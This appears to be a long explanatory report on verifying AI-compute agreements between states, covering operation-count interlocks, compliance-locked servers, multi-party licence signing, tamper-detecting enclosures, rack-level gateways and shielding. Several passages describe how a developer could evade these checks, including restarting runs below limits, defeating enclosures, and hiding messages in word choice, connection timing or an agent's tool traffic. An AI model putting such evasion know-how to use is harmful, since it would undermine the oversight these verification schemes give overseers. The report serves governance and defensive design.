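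Data from outside the cluster is a bigger problem. A developer could stop a run just below the limit, save the partly trained model, and load it into a new session as "training data" with the operation count back at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect the incoming data and sign its hash, or that the interlocks could accept only data whose hash had been registered months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10^27 by restarting. The interlocks could accept small amounts of data immediately without either safeguard, but they would have to keep a running total.

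Some of the computation used to develop a model would not be counted. If a chip generates a thousand practice answers and discards 999, the computation spent on the discarded answers may never be recorded in the final model's history. A developer could also train several specialised models separately, each below the limit, and combine them outside the sealed servers. Petrie and colleagues expect such a combination to be less capable than one large model, so a somewhat lower limit might compensate. Their expectation is plausible for the designs they had in mind, but it is a guess about how AI will develop.

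A compromised guarantee processor could do more damage than an AI chip that reports falsely. It could hide all the work that had passed through it by leaving entries out of its log. It could also insert an extremely large number. The other interlocks always keep the larger number, so they would keep this one, and if they were enforcing a limit, they would all stop work.

### Servers that refuse forbidden work

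A compliance-locked server refuses any job that breaks its rules, which the FlexHEG reports call enforcement. The guarantee processor already calculates the count before it releases a result, so it can also withhold the result or block the next operation. Other rules could require a safety test partway through training, or require a finished model to be encrypted so that it runs only on other locked servers.

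The server's refusal to do forbidden work is the only part of the design that still works on chips the Verifier has lost track of. Monitoring is useful only if someone can demand the evidence, and smugglers will not send in certificates. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that stolen or smuggled chips would go on refusing forbidden work even where no inspector could reach them. A server could also refuse to run unless a trusted computer nearby answered its signals quickly enough to show that the server was in a permitted country.

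The lock does nothing about chips that don't have it, and no chip has it yet. If only some data centres have locked servers, a developer willing to break the rules openly will use the others. Aarne and Petrie would therefore begin with a census of existing chips, recall some for a retrofit and watch the factories that make new ones. A state with its own chip industry could still leave the arrangement by making chips without locks, though producing a useful number would take time.

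The enclosure also has to withstand an owner with plenty of time. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they don't know what each break-in would cost. About 8,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a year, so a smuggler who wanted that much computation would have to open 1,000 eight-chip servers without triggering the mechanism that destroys the chips. That would be slow and expensive. A firmware flaw would be much more serious, because the same attack would work on all 1,000 servers.

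### Who can switch the servers off?

Rules have to change as AI changes, and an owner could avoid a new rule by not installing it. The usual solution is an operating licence that expires, perhaps every three months. The server stops working when its licence expires, and it can get a new one only if it has installed the latest rules. An expiring licence is also the only reliable way to switch a server off remotely, because an owner could block a message telling the server to stop but couldn't forge a new licence.

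Whoever signs the licences could threaten to shut down another country's AI industry during a trade dispute or a war, which is very close to what the Chinese regulator feared in the H20. Nvidia's objection to kill switches also applies, even if every government behaves well, because anyone who stole the signing key would have the same power.

FlexHEG requires several parties to approve each update. Each server stores the public keys of *n* parties and installs an update only if at least *k* of them have signed it. To check this, the guarantee processor computes a hash of the update and counts the valid signatures from different parties on its list. No single government can then impose a rule, and a thief would have to steal *k* keys to get an update accepted.

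But the same number also determines who can block an update. If *k* signatures are necessary, any *n* − *k* + 1 parties can prevent one by refusing to sign. For five states:

| Signatures required | States needed to impose a rule | States needed to block an update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring unanimity prevents any state from imposing a rule alone, but if licences expire, it also lets any state shut down all the others' servers by blocking renewal. Aarne and Petrie discuss a deliberate version of this, in which each bloc can disable much of the others' computing. They don't expect blocs to use this power often, but it would give a state that was falling behind some leverage to slow the leader down or obtain a share of its technology. The leader would therefore have reason to refuse such an arrangement.

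Petrie and Aarne allow different thresholds for different kinds of update, so the parties could separate the two decisions. A new restriction might need four signatures out of five, while renewing a licence under the existing rules might need only one. No small group could then shut anyone down. But a state caught cheating could keep renewing its own licences, so the lock could no longer be used as a punishment and would only enforce the rules already on the server.

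Another safeguard is a baseline set of rules that a server falls back on when its licence expires. It might allow any work on a small group of chips, or keep approved models running, so that hospitals and businesses don't lose their services in a political dispute. The level is hard to choose because a generous baseline lets a cheat continue most of its work, while a strict one is almost the same as switching the server off. The baseline is also only useful if it is permanent, so nobody can force owners to fix a security flaw in it.

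Multi-party approval covers only the official way of changing a server. It does not protect against a hidden command in the guarantee processor that bypasses the signature check, or against a fault that shuts the server down on a certain date. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor and that the server run only when the two agree. Neither bloc could then secretly permit forbidden work, but either could stop the server by making its own processor disagree. With three processors and a majority vote, one saboteur could not stop the server alone, but the blocs would have to find a third supplier that each trusted not to side with the other.

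Two rival states could each lock their own servers to an agreed rule for a fixed period without giving anyone else an off switch. During that period, even the state that owned the servers could not remove the rule, and the servers would prove to the other state that the lock was in place. Neither state would hold a key to the other's servers, though both would still depend on a design without backdoors. The danger is that one state lets its commitment lapse, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes renewing commitments well before they expire. If commitments lasted a year and had to be renewed three months early, a missed renewal would give the other state three months' warning.

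## Tamper-detecting enclosures that have been built and tested

If the owner of a sealed server can open it undetected, others have little reason to trust what its guarantee processor signs. Engineers have built tamper-detecting enclosures that range in size from part of an expansion card to a shipping container. The smallest are commercial products that have been used for decades, while the larger ones are laboratory prototypes.

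| Enclosure | Space it protects | What it measures | Result of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4765 | Part of an expansion card | Damage to a conductive mesh, temperature, voltage | Keys erased within microseconds |
| B-TREPID | A circuit board | Electrical properties of a mesh | The device can no longer derive its key |
| Rotating mesh | One or two Raspberry Pi computers | Damage to a spinning mesh, and its speed | Keys erased, by design |
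| Anti-Tamper Radio | A server 45 × 76 × 9 cm | Radio reflections inside the case | Alarm, then erasure by design |
| Radio room monitor | A steel container 6 m long | Radio reflections in the room | A distant Verifier receives a wrong answer |

### Meshes around a circuit board

The IBM 4765 is a hardware security module, a small computer that stores secret keys and uses them in calculations, for instance when a bank approves a payment. Such modules typically sit inside a flexible foil covered with fine conductive traces. A monitoring circuit continuously checks whether a trace has been cut, which interrupts the current, or two have been connected, which causes a short circuit.

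According to IBM (2012), the 4765 responds to an intrusion by wiping, within microseconds, the memory that holds its most important keys. Other stored secrets are encrypted with those keys, so they become unreadable too. Sensors also trigger erasure at extreme temperatures and voltages. Erasure destroys the key the module uses to sign its reports, so it can't pass for a working module afterwards. Earlier IBM models could return to service after an alarm, without their old secrets, but the 4765 cannot.

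The main security standard for such devices is the US government's FIPS 140, which has four levels. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) explains that from Level 3 upwards, devices must detect physical attacks and erase their secrets. One Level 3 device, which Amazon uses in its cloud, has a hard metal case with a switch under the removable cover. The 4765 reached Level 4, the highest. Its certificate covers the hardware and the basic start-up software but not the programs that customers add, so the parties to a treaty would have to examine the monitoring software separately.

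A mesh becomes less sensitive as it gets larger. Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can’t Touch This*, calculate that a fault 5 millimetres square changes the resistance of a mesh 10 centimetres square by about 0.25 per cent. If a single mesh covered the whole surface of the server in the table, the same fault would change its resistance by about 0.003 per cent, which normal temperature changes could easily hide. Engineers could divide the mesh into many separate circuits, but each would need its own monitoring.

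### An envelope that supplies its own key

A battery must power the 4765's sensors whenever the module is unplugged. Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that batteries make such devices heavier, less robust and harder to ship, and prevent long storage. A battery also limits how much power the sensors can use, and so how precisely they can measure.

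Their alternative is a physical unclonable function, or PUF, which derives a key from small, random differences that arise in manufacturing. In *B-TREPID* (2018), Immler and colleagues applied this to an envelope around a circuit board. It works in four steps:

1. When the device is switched on, a circuit under the envelope checks the mesh for cuts and short circuits.
2. If it finds none, it measures the capacitance between the electrodes in the mesh, which is their ability to store charge. The pattern is different in every envelope.
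3. It converts the measurements into a key.
4. The device uses the key to decrypt its stored data.

The key doesn't exist while the power is off, so there is nothing to erase. Damaging the envelope changes the measurements, so the circuit produces the wrong key and the data stay encrypted.

Petrie and Aarne point out that deriving a key might take seconds, while an active sensor can respond in about a millisecond. An envelope around a running computer therefore needs active sensing as well. A PUF also protects only what its key encrypts. To stop a Prover from using a stolen AI chip, the key would have to decrypt something the chip can't work without, such as its firmware. If one employee of the manufacturer leaked an unencrypted copy of the firmware, that copy would work on every chip of that type.

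Götte and Scheuermann note that the design also limits the board's area and the height of its components, and that its measuring circuits are expensive.

### A mesh that spins

Götte and Scheuermann replace a fine mesh with a coarse one that moves quickly. In their prototype, strips of ordinary circuit board rotate around a stationary computer, so each strip sweeps past every part of the surface once per turn. An intruder would have to work on the strips while they move or stop them first.

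A sensor on the rotating part detects any braking by measuring the outward acceleration, *a* = *ω*²*r*, where *ω* is the rotation speed in radians per second and *r* is the distance from the axis. At 1,000 turns per minute and 10 centimetres from the axis, the acceleration is about 110 times that of gravity. Halving the speed reduces the acceleration to a quarter, a change that even a cheap sensor can detect.

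The prototype exceeded 1,000 turns per minute, though it vibrated so much that the researchers had to clamp it to a workbench. At steady speeds the sensor's readings closely matched the theory, with an error of up to 8 per cent at very low speed. These tests show that braking is easy to detect. Nobody tried to break in, so the tests don't provide a detection rate for intrusions. The point where the shaft passes through the mesh still needs better protection.

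The main obstacle for an AI server is space. A server 45 centimetres wide and 9 centimetres high would need a rotating cylinder about 46 centimetres across, so it would take up the height of five servers in a rack.

### Radio reflections inside a server

Anti-Tamper Radio detects tampering without a mesh. One antenna inside a metal case transmits a signal and another receives it. The signal bounces off everything in the case, so adding an object or moving a cable changes the received signal.

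Staat and colleagues compared each measurement with a reference they had recorded when the case was intact. If the signal strength at one frequency was *b* in the reference and is *a* now, the deviation is *d* = 1 − 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²). This is 0 when nothing has changed and 0.2 when the signal has doubled. They averaged *d* over hundreds of frequencies and raised an alarm if the average passed a threshold.

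A robot simulated intrusions by lowering metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres deep. A harder test ran for ten days with a working Dell server, whose processors alternated between idling and full load and changed temperature by more than 20 °C. Before the test, the researchers recorded 300 measurements under varying load and discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that fluctuated most.

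With a laboratory instrument, the system detected a 1-millimetre needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, with no false alarms. With radio chips costing less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108. All 117 positions were in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The robot could reach about 50 others, mostly where the signal was too weak. Protecting those would take more antennas. The researchers also set the detection threshold after the test, just high enough to avoid false alarms. The results therefore show how well the system can distinguish between the needle being present and absent, but not how often a threshold chosen in advance would fail.

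In a follow-up on a desktop computer, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tried to reduce the range of radio frequencies, because the original system used 7 gigahertz of spectrum, much of it regulated. With the full range, the system detected a 0.3-millimetre needle at all 250 positions. With a band of only 20 megahertz it missed many of them, and switching on a fan made matters much worse:

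| 20-megahertz band | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, higher threshold, adjustable surface | 0% | 23% |

The adjustable surface in the last row is a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case. Software can switch each reflector between two states, and the researchers searched for a combination that made the signal insensitive to the fan. The panel also lets the system change its radio pattern in secret, which would make it harder for an outsider to prepare a false signal that hides an intrusion.

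Both experiments used ordinary computers. AI servers have stronger cooling and larger swings in power, so the error rates may not apply to them. Both experiments also kept the measuring equipment outside the case, whereas a real system would have to protect its own electronics.

### Radio reflections in a room

Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, extended the idea to a whole room, with stored nuclear warheads in mind. They put steel drums, two antennas and 20 small motorized metal mirrors in a shipping container. Turning the mirrors changes the radio reflections, so each arrangement of the mirrors produces its own radio response.

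An inspector visits once, tries a random selection of arrangements, records the responses and keeps the list secret. The room is then closed. From abroad, the inspector regularly sends the host an arrangement from the list, and the host has to return the matching response quickly, perhaps within a minute. If something in the room has moved, the response will be wrong. The host can't replay an old recording because the inspector never sends the same arrangement twice.

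Over four weeks of measurements, responses to the same arrangement stayed similar enough to recognise. Moving a drum by about 1 millimetre changed the response by more than the normal variation. Moving it by 7.5 millimetres changed the response as much as removing it.

The host might try to learn all the responses in advance. The researchers estimate that the mirrors have at least 8^20 distinguishable arrangements, or about 10^18. Measuring them all at 0.4 seconds each would take some 15 billion years. Machine learning is a more realistic threat, because a model could predict responses the host had never measured. The researchers' best model failed after training on about a million examples, but they estimate that 11 million would be enough. The host could collect that many in about eight weeks, so a system meant to run for years would need more mirrors.

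An unusual advantage of the room monitor for a treaty is that the Verifier needs neither tamper-resistant sensors nor a secure communication line at the site. But it works only if nothing in the room moves, so it can't be used in a working data centre, where technicians and fans are moving. It would suit a storeroom for AI chips that the parties have agreed to take out of service.

### Heat, cables and repairs

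The newer IBM 4770 module uses at most 23.44 watts. Petrie and Aarne give 1,200 watts as the maximum for one Nvidia B200 chip, so a server's eight chips can use 9,600 watts, about 400 times as much, and its other components add to that.

Traditional enclosures can't carry away this much heat, because manufacturers embed the mesh in resin, which conducts heat poorly. Götte and Scheuermann work through an example with a layer 5 millimetres thick and 5 centimetres square. Its thermal resistance is its thickness divided by its conductivity and its area:

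*R* = 0.005 / (1 × 0.0025) = 2 °C per watt

If the processor can be 60 °C hotter than the surrounding air, only 30 watts can pass through the resin layer. A good heatsink attached directly to the processor has a resistance of about 0.1 °C per watt and could remove 600 watts. Passing a B200's 1,200 watts through the resin would require a temperature difference of 2,400 °C.

Air or liquid therefore has to cross the boundary. Air can flow through the gaps between the rotating mesh's strips. For a fixed case, Petrie and Aarne suggest covering the air openings with metal-coated foam, which blocks any straight path into the case. A radio system could monitor the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, the coolant inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop through an exchanger in the wall. No coolant would cross the boundary, but the exchanger would take up space and a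 leak inside the case would be hard to repair.

Cables also need openings in the enclosure. Security modules bring power and data in along a winding path between layers of mesh, which is practical for a few thin conductors. But an eight-chip server may have a network cable for each chip, as well as thick power cables and a maintenance connection. With radio monitoring, technicians would also have to firmly fasten the cables inside the enclosure, because a cable that shifts changes the radio reflections.

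Vibration is more of a problem for radio systems than for the rotating mesh. Götte and Scheuermann expect it to cause the mesh little trouble, since even the 2011 Tohoku earthquake produced only about 0.3 g, while the mesh's sensor constantly measures around 100 g. A radio system has no such margin because it detects changes of a millimetre or less, so a loose panel could set it off.

Because servers need repairs, it is better if people can open and close the enclosure again. After a legitimate repair, a radio system needs only a new reference measurement, and technicians can take the rotating mesh apart without special tools. But someone has to make sure that nobody tampers with the server while its protection is off. Götte and Scheuermann propose giving a technician a digital pass to stop one particular machine during a set period, with independent witnesses if necessary. For a treaty,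 the witnesses would include the Verifier's inspectors. At one and a half openings per server a year, the upper estimate from Meta's Llama 3 training run, 100,000 servers would need about 400 supervised repairs a day.

### Ten thousand false alarms a year

Suppose each enclosure raises one false alarm every ten years, which would be very good for a single device. With 100,000 enclosures, there would be 10,000 false alarms a year, or about 27 a day.

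None of the radio tests comes close to demonstrating such a low rate. If a device runs for a time *T* without a false alarm, researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is no higher than 3/*T*. Ten days without a false alarm on one server are therefore compatible with a rate of about 110 a year. To show that the rate is no higher than one in ten years, researchers would need 30 years of operation without a false alarm, such as 100 servers running for nearly four months. They would have to fix the threshold beforehand and assume that alarms occur independently.

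Alarms would often come in groups. The 4770 may permanently disable itself if the surrounding temperature leaves the range of 5 to 40 °C during operation, or if humidity or air pressure goes outside its limits. A cooling failure could push a whole room of similar enclosures past the temperature limit at once. Staat and colleagues would also treat any loss of power to the monitoring system as a possible intrusion, so a batch of bad batteries could cause hundreds of alarms.

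The cost of false alarms depends on what an alarm does. If each one destroys a $300,000 server, 10,000 false alarms a year would cost $3 billion. Erasing only the keys is much cheaper. A training run the size of Meta's, on 2,000 eight-chip servers, would have a false alarm about every 44 hours, while Meta's run stopped for other reasons roughly every three hours. The developer would lose some of the work done since the model was last saved, but the extra interruptions would be tolerable.

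### Erasing keys or sending an inspector

Automatic erasure works when nobody is watching and is the only response fast enough to protect a key from someone who has just broken in. An inspector arriving the next day would be too late to prevent the theft, though the Verifier could still stop accepting that key.

False alarms do less harm if the alarm only calls an inspector, because each one wastes a few hours of work rather than a server. The threshold can therefore be lower. The system can also wait for several abnormal readings in a row, or someone can check the camera footage first, so that fewer harmless disturbances lead to a visit. If each visit took two inspectors half a day, 27 alarms a day would keep 27 inspectors busy full-time.

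The greater danger is that inspectors stop taking alarms seriously. If a Prover broke into ten enclosures in a year and all ten raised an alarm, only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. The Prover could make this worse by deliberately setting off false alarms. Inspectors would need to examine each alarm closely enough to tell a faulty sensor from an intrusion, and look for patterns such as a site with far more alarms than its neighbours.

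A reasonable compromise is to erase the signing key automatically but leave the AI chips intact. The server can't produce valid reports until an inspector has examined it and installed a new key, so the Verifier learns of the problem even if the Prover doesn't report it. A false alarm then requires an inspection and results in some lost computing time. The 4765 already uses more than one level of response. Damage to the mesh erases the keys, while removing the card from its slot only sets a warning, and the customer's software controls what happens next.

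This compromise would not suit a server that must keep blocking forbidden work after a break-in. Such a server would have to disable its chips, so it would need a far lower false-alarm rate.

### The record of certified devices and seals

Petrie and Aarne counted four security modules on sale in April 2025 with the highest FIPS 140 rating, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. But researchers have broken an older IBM module, and others have defeated the tamper protection of two payment terminals. The public record is probably incomplete, because manufacturers reveal little about their designs and a government that found a weakness would have good reason to keep it secret.

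Certification shows that a product passed particular tests at a particular time. NIST now keeps *Certificate #3410*, for the Level 4 IBM 4768, on its historical list because the certificate expired, not because anyone reported a flaw. A treaty could outlast the certificates of the equipment it depended on, so the parties would have to keep testing that equipment against new methods.

Seals are simpler because they only record interference for someone to find later. Götte and Scheuermann describe several that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to monitor nuclear material. One is a metal cap with random scratches and blobs of solder inside, and another contains optical fibres cut at random. Inspectors record the pattern when they attach the seal and later check that it still matches, much as a PUF compares electrical measurements. The agency also has an electronic seal that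 monitors a cable and protects its own circuits with a mesh.

Petrie and Aarne mention that people could apparently defeat some Cold War seals. Strong walls cannot replace tamper detection. Götte and Scheuermann cite a 1973 lecture at the US National Security Agency, which held that even the best safes would withstand an expert for only several minutes.

### Is tamper evidence enough against a state?

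Ansari recommends evidence of tampering as the standard. Whether that is enough against a state depends on how many enclosures the state needs to open and how quickly it can benefit from opening them.

A violator would need 1,000 eight-chip H100 servers to perform 10^26 operations in a year. If each break-in independently had a 1 per cent chance of raising an alarm or leaving a trace that inspectors find, the chance that all 1,000 would go undetected would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Assuming independence, even a mediocre enclosure would therefore be a strong deterrent.

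A state could buy copies of the enclosure, practise until it had a method that left no trace, and then use that method on all 1,000 servers. The radio tests suggest this is a real concern, because the positions where a needle was hard to detect stayed that way throughout the ten days. The best defence is to make enclosures differ from one another, with random features like those in the IAEA's seals or radio patterns that change in secret. Combining several unrelated detection methods also helps, since the state would have to defeat all of them on the same server.

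Cameras are a useful addition because opening 1,000 servers takes many people and a lot of time. Data centres usually have cameras, but the Prover controls them. Tobisch and colleagues warn that when the other side owns the building, it is hard to show that footage is live and comes from the right place. The Verifier would therefore need its own cameras in tamper-detecting cases. Even then, frequent repairs would give the Prover an excuse for having servers open. Moving all repairs to one filmed workshop, with an inspector present, would remove most of that excuse.

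The interval between inspections matters as much as the quality of the seals. If inspectors came every three months and received no alarms between visits, a Prover with 4,000 such servers could finish the same computation before the next one. Random visits and remote alarms would make this much riskier for the Prover.

Tamper evidence offers little protection against a state that decides to break the agreement openly. A state with 100,000 eight-chip H100 servers could complete 10^26 operations less than four days after opening the enclosures, assuming the chips worked together efficiently. The other side would know almost immediately but would have only those few days to respond.

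## Enclosing a rack or a shipping container: the Oxford proposal of 2025

Sealing every server separately requires more seals, alarms and repairs. Harack and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose sizing the enclosure to the workload. Large models need many chips at once, so the natural unit to enclose is often a pod, though they also consider a shipping container and a whole building. They know of no existing system that lets a Prover keep its computing secret and still prove all of it, but they think the hardware of 2025 could come close.

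### From a pod to a neutral data centre

Suppose a company runs a model on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, and has to show another state that it ran only what it declared:

1. Inspectors from both sides check the rack's hardware and cabling. They leave a metre or so of empty space around it, so that neighbouring machines cannot easily pick up stray signals.
2. Every data cable from the rack runs to a gateway. The gateway stores a full copy of the traffic for the Prover and sends commitments to the Verifier.
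3. A second gateway does the same at the edge of the building. An answer to an outside customer then leaves a trace in two places, and a Prover who wants to hide it has to defeat both devices.
4. When a check is due, the Prover encrypts the stored data and sends it to a neutral data centre. The key travels separately, locked so that only one particular machine there can use it.
5. Computers at the neutral centre check the data and the declared work, then apply the Verifier's tests, which the Prover cannot read. Both sides learn the result, and the centre deletes the data.

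The gateway might commit to whole files instead of individual packets. This would require fewer commitments but more complicated software, because the gateway would have to detect where each file begins and ends.

A commitment also protects a secret only if the data are hard to guess. Chat services often send an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a model typically chooses each token from about 200,000. A Verifier could compute the commitment for every possible one-token packet in advance, then look up which token was sent. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess any meaningful passage shorter than about seven tokens within a month. Committing to 100 packets at a time removes the problem.

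The neutral centre is the hardest part to build because it would hold secrets from both sides. Harack and colleagues would have a third state or an international body run it, and nothing would enter or leave unless the Prover and the Verifier both agreed. Each side might also keep the power to wipe or destroy the centre's memory without the other's consent if someone attacked the site. Putting several centres in different countries would prevent one host from using a shutdown as a threat. But Harack and colleagues concede that no civilian AI data centre is thought to be able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state. They treat the centre's feasibility as a major crux for AI verification.

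If software cannot settle a dispute, the Oxford proposal suggests admitting human assessors who report one bit per judgement, such as "compliant" or "not compliant". Because an assessor's memory cannot be wiped like a computer's, the assessors might have to accept a ban of several years on working for any government or leading AI company. The most extreme version, in which they would live at an isolated site for years, looks unworkable in most cases even to its proposers.

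States could also train models in the neutral centre. The data would then never have to leave the centre for checking, and a state that quit the agreement would risk losing the chips it had placed there.

### Building a digital perimeter

Harack and colleagues use the term "digital perimeter" for a boundary that data cannot cross without the Verifier noticing. The gateways described above can create one. So can an air gap, where the site has no outside network connection and couriers carry encrypted files in and out.

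In a third version, the gateway uses two keys, one from each side, to encrypt everything that leaves. Copying the output is useless until both sides release their keys. A Prover that had trained a model for months could not use it until the Verifier was satisfied, so the Prover would have a strong reason to answer questions quickly. The Verifier could also withhold its key to delay a rival's product. Combining double encryption with gateway records would keep a stolen copy unreadable and make the theft easier to trace.

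All of these designs assume that both sides know what hardware is inside. For equipment that moves, Harack and colleagues propose a hardware verification facility, a guarded workshop where both sides examine it together. Taking turns at separate sites would not work, because whoever had the equipment last could have altered it. If the tests were quick and cheap, a random process could partly solve this problem by deciding who tests next and when testing stops. Anyone who tampered with the equipment would then risk the other side examining it again.

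Joint examination works well for cables, circuit boards and simple monitoring chips, but it does not show what is inside the AI chips. The parties therefore still have to decide where to put the boundary around those chips.

### The wall of an NVL72 rack

A larger enclosure needs less monitoring equipment but hides more computation. NVIDIA lists 130 terabytes per second of internal bandwidth for the GB200 rack's NVLink network. That figure counts traffic in both directions. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists 900 gigabytes per second per chip in each direction, or about 65 terabytes per second each way for all 72 chips.

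NVIDIA's *DGX GB200* lists 72 ports of 400 gigabits per second for outside traffic, which add up to 3.6 terabytes per second each way. The internal network is therefore about 18 times faster. Dividing the headline figures would wrongly give 36. The rack also has 36 cards with two ports each. If each of those ports ran at 200 gigabits per second, the external total would rise to 5.4 terabytes per second and the ratio would fall to 12.

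The same comparison can be made per chip, this time including a whole building. The figure for the building comes from Cankaya and colleagues, who assume that it holds 100,000 older Hopper chips answering users at full speed in a wasteful data format.

| Boundary | Traffic per chip (GB/s) | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Between a chip and its memory | 8,000, both directions | Calculations within the chip |
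| Around one chip and its memory | 900 each way | Work that fits on one chip |
| Around a 72-chip rack | 50 each way | Anything 72 chips can do together |
| Around a 100,000-chip building | 0.0004 outward | Possibly a complete training run |

Moving the boundary from the rack to the building cuts the traffic per chip by a factor of about 100,000, which makes the building very cheap to monitor. But a developer could train a forbidden model inside the building while sending out only ordinary answers.

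Whether a developer could break a rule undetected inside a single rack depends on what the rule limits. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the rack is equivalent to 180 H100s and would need more than four years to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 16 racks, and the traffic between them would pass through their gateways. Eight racks in one container could reach the threshold in about 200 days without any traffic crossing the container's wall. If the limit were 10^26 operations, the same container would need five and a half years to reach it. A rack-sized boundary therefore suits rules about large training runs but does little to enforce rules about small models or how people use finished ones.

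The natural size of the enclosure may also grow. *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 Delivers Trillion-Parameter LLM Training and Real-Time Inference* says a single NVLink network can connect up to 576 chips, with more than 1,000 terabytes per second of total bandwidth. Enclosing only part of such a network would mean tapping its fastest links.

### Where to put the taps

Baker and colleagues compare taps at different levels. A tap on NVLink, or on the connection between an AI chip and its memory, could capture the most information. But engineers would have to modify some of the fastest links in the industry, the NVLink design is proprietary, and manufacturers package the memory together with the chip. According to DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference*, each Blackwell chip has 18 NVLink links, so one rack would have 1,296 to monitor. By comparison, the rack has at most 144 external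 ports.

Taps between servers or racks handle around 100 gigabytes per second each, and the network equipment is more modular and has more open specifications. Newer hardware is making tapping harder. NVIDIA lists the same internal bandwidth for the GB300 rack as for the GB200, but the GB300's successor has twice as much bandwidth both inside the rack and between racks, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

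Storage is a tighter limit than the taps. At 100 gigabytes per second, a tap fills a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. An NVL72 rack sending data through its 72 main ports at full speed would fill the same drive in less than a third of a second and produce 311,000 terabytes a day. At the price Cankaya and colleagues use, €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, storing one day's traffic would cost about €5.6 million, more than the rack itself costs. Real traffic is lighter, but storing even a tenth of that amount for months would be far too expensive.

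Storing all the traffic at the edge of a building is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the Prover would have to keep at most 1.26 million terabytes a year for 100,000 chips, at a cost of €22.5 million, or less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. One rack could send out about that much data in four days.

Baker and colleagues therefore expect taps inside a data centre to record random samples, process the data immediately, or both. A practical arrangement would keep complete records at the building's edge and samples at each rack. Sampling would work well for detecting a training run spread over many racks, because such a run has to exchange data repeatedly for weeks.

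### Encrypted traffic and hidden messages

A tap on an encrypted link records only encrypted data. The commitments still work, because they fix the encrypted version, but the Verifier cannot check what the data mean until the Prover supplies the key. Confidential computing makes encrypted links more common.

Harack and colleagues note that most AI hardware cannot encrypt its fastest connections, though Nvidia's Blackwell generation began to change this. A tap could therefore, in principle, directly read the data that older Ampere and Hopper chips exchange over NVLink. This advantage is limited because those links are also the hardest to tap. An operator can encrypt the slower links between servers in software with little overhead, so the parties would need a rule that traffic stays readable or that the Prover hands over the keys.

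Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing keys only to computers that the Prover supervises, or switching confidential computing off in normal operation and testing it on a small share of machines. If the Prover discloses keys, Harack and colleagues propose creating new ones for each job, so that checking one record never exposes a chip's permanent secret key. Because the choice of keys can also carry a hidden message, Cankaya and colleagues would have both sides generate the keys jointly.

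Readable traffic can also hide data. When a language model writes an answer, several next words are often about equally good. Software could choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, and the answer would look normal to the customer and anyone reading the records. Re-running the model exposes this only if the re-run exactly reproduces answers that have not been altered, so that a changed word shows up as a mismatch.

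A Prover can send information by choosing when a connection breaks. If an answer could have stopped at any of 8,000 tokens, the choice of stopping point conveys about 13 bits. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a Prover with 200,000 chips could send roughly 1,000 bits a day this way without exceeding the normal failure rate. They suggest that the gateway could add fake failures to obscure the message.

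AI agents make the problem much worse. An agent that browses the web can innocently contact thousands of sites and send each of them different text. Harack and colleagues warn that verifying such work may be impossible, because the model can send and receive data through its tools. Their scheme suits a model that answers from memory much better than it suits the agents of late 2026.

### Shielding chips that nobody can inspect

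A gateway is useful only if data cannot leave the enclosure any other way. Nobody can confirm that an AI chip contains no transmitter, so the enclosure has to block any signal the chip might send.

How well the enclosure has to work depends on what the Prover wants to send. Sending a one-terabyte model within a year requires a steady rate of about 250,000 bits per second. That rate is practically impossible to reach with heat and difficult with sound, so radio, light and electrical signals in the power cable are the main concerns. But a kilobyte of results would take just over two hours to send at only one bit per second. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every bit is probably futile.

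The obvious defence is a Faraday cage, a closed metal shell that weakens radio waves. If the cage lets through one ten-billionth of the radio power, a one-watt transmitter inside would still produce about 10^−10 watts outside, and a mobile phone can pick up a signal roughly a thousandth as strong. A receiver hidden in the wall next to the cage could therefore pick up the transmission, although one several kilometres away almost certainly could not. The Verifier would need to control the space just outside the cage as well as the cage itself.

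Baker and colleagues describe a similar layout for computers that the Verifier uses to analyse the Prover's secrets. The Verifier runs the machines in an inner room, while people trusted by the Prover control an outer room, block signals and search everyone who leaves. In a Prover's own data centre, the Prover could run the machines in the inner room and the Verifier's staff could control the outer room.

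Radio receivers in the gap between the rooms would add another check. They would be closer to a transmitter inside than any receiver outside, so they would detect a strong signal first. But a Prover could send data slowly by spreading a weak signal over many frequencies in a secret pattern, which would look like noise to anyone who didn't know the pattern. If the receivers detected nothing, that would therefore be good evidence against fast transmission but only weak evidence against slow transmission.

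The power cable needs its own safeguard, because chips can send signals through it by varying how much power they draw. DataCrunch puts an NVL72 rack at about 120 kilowatts, so eight racks would draw nearly a megawatt. A battery holding about 2.7 kilowatt-hours could supply that for ten seconds and smooth out the faster changes in power draw. Slower changes would still leak information, at perhaps a few bits per minute.

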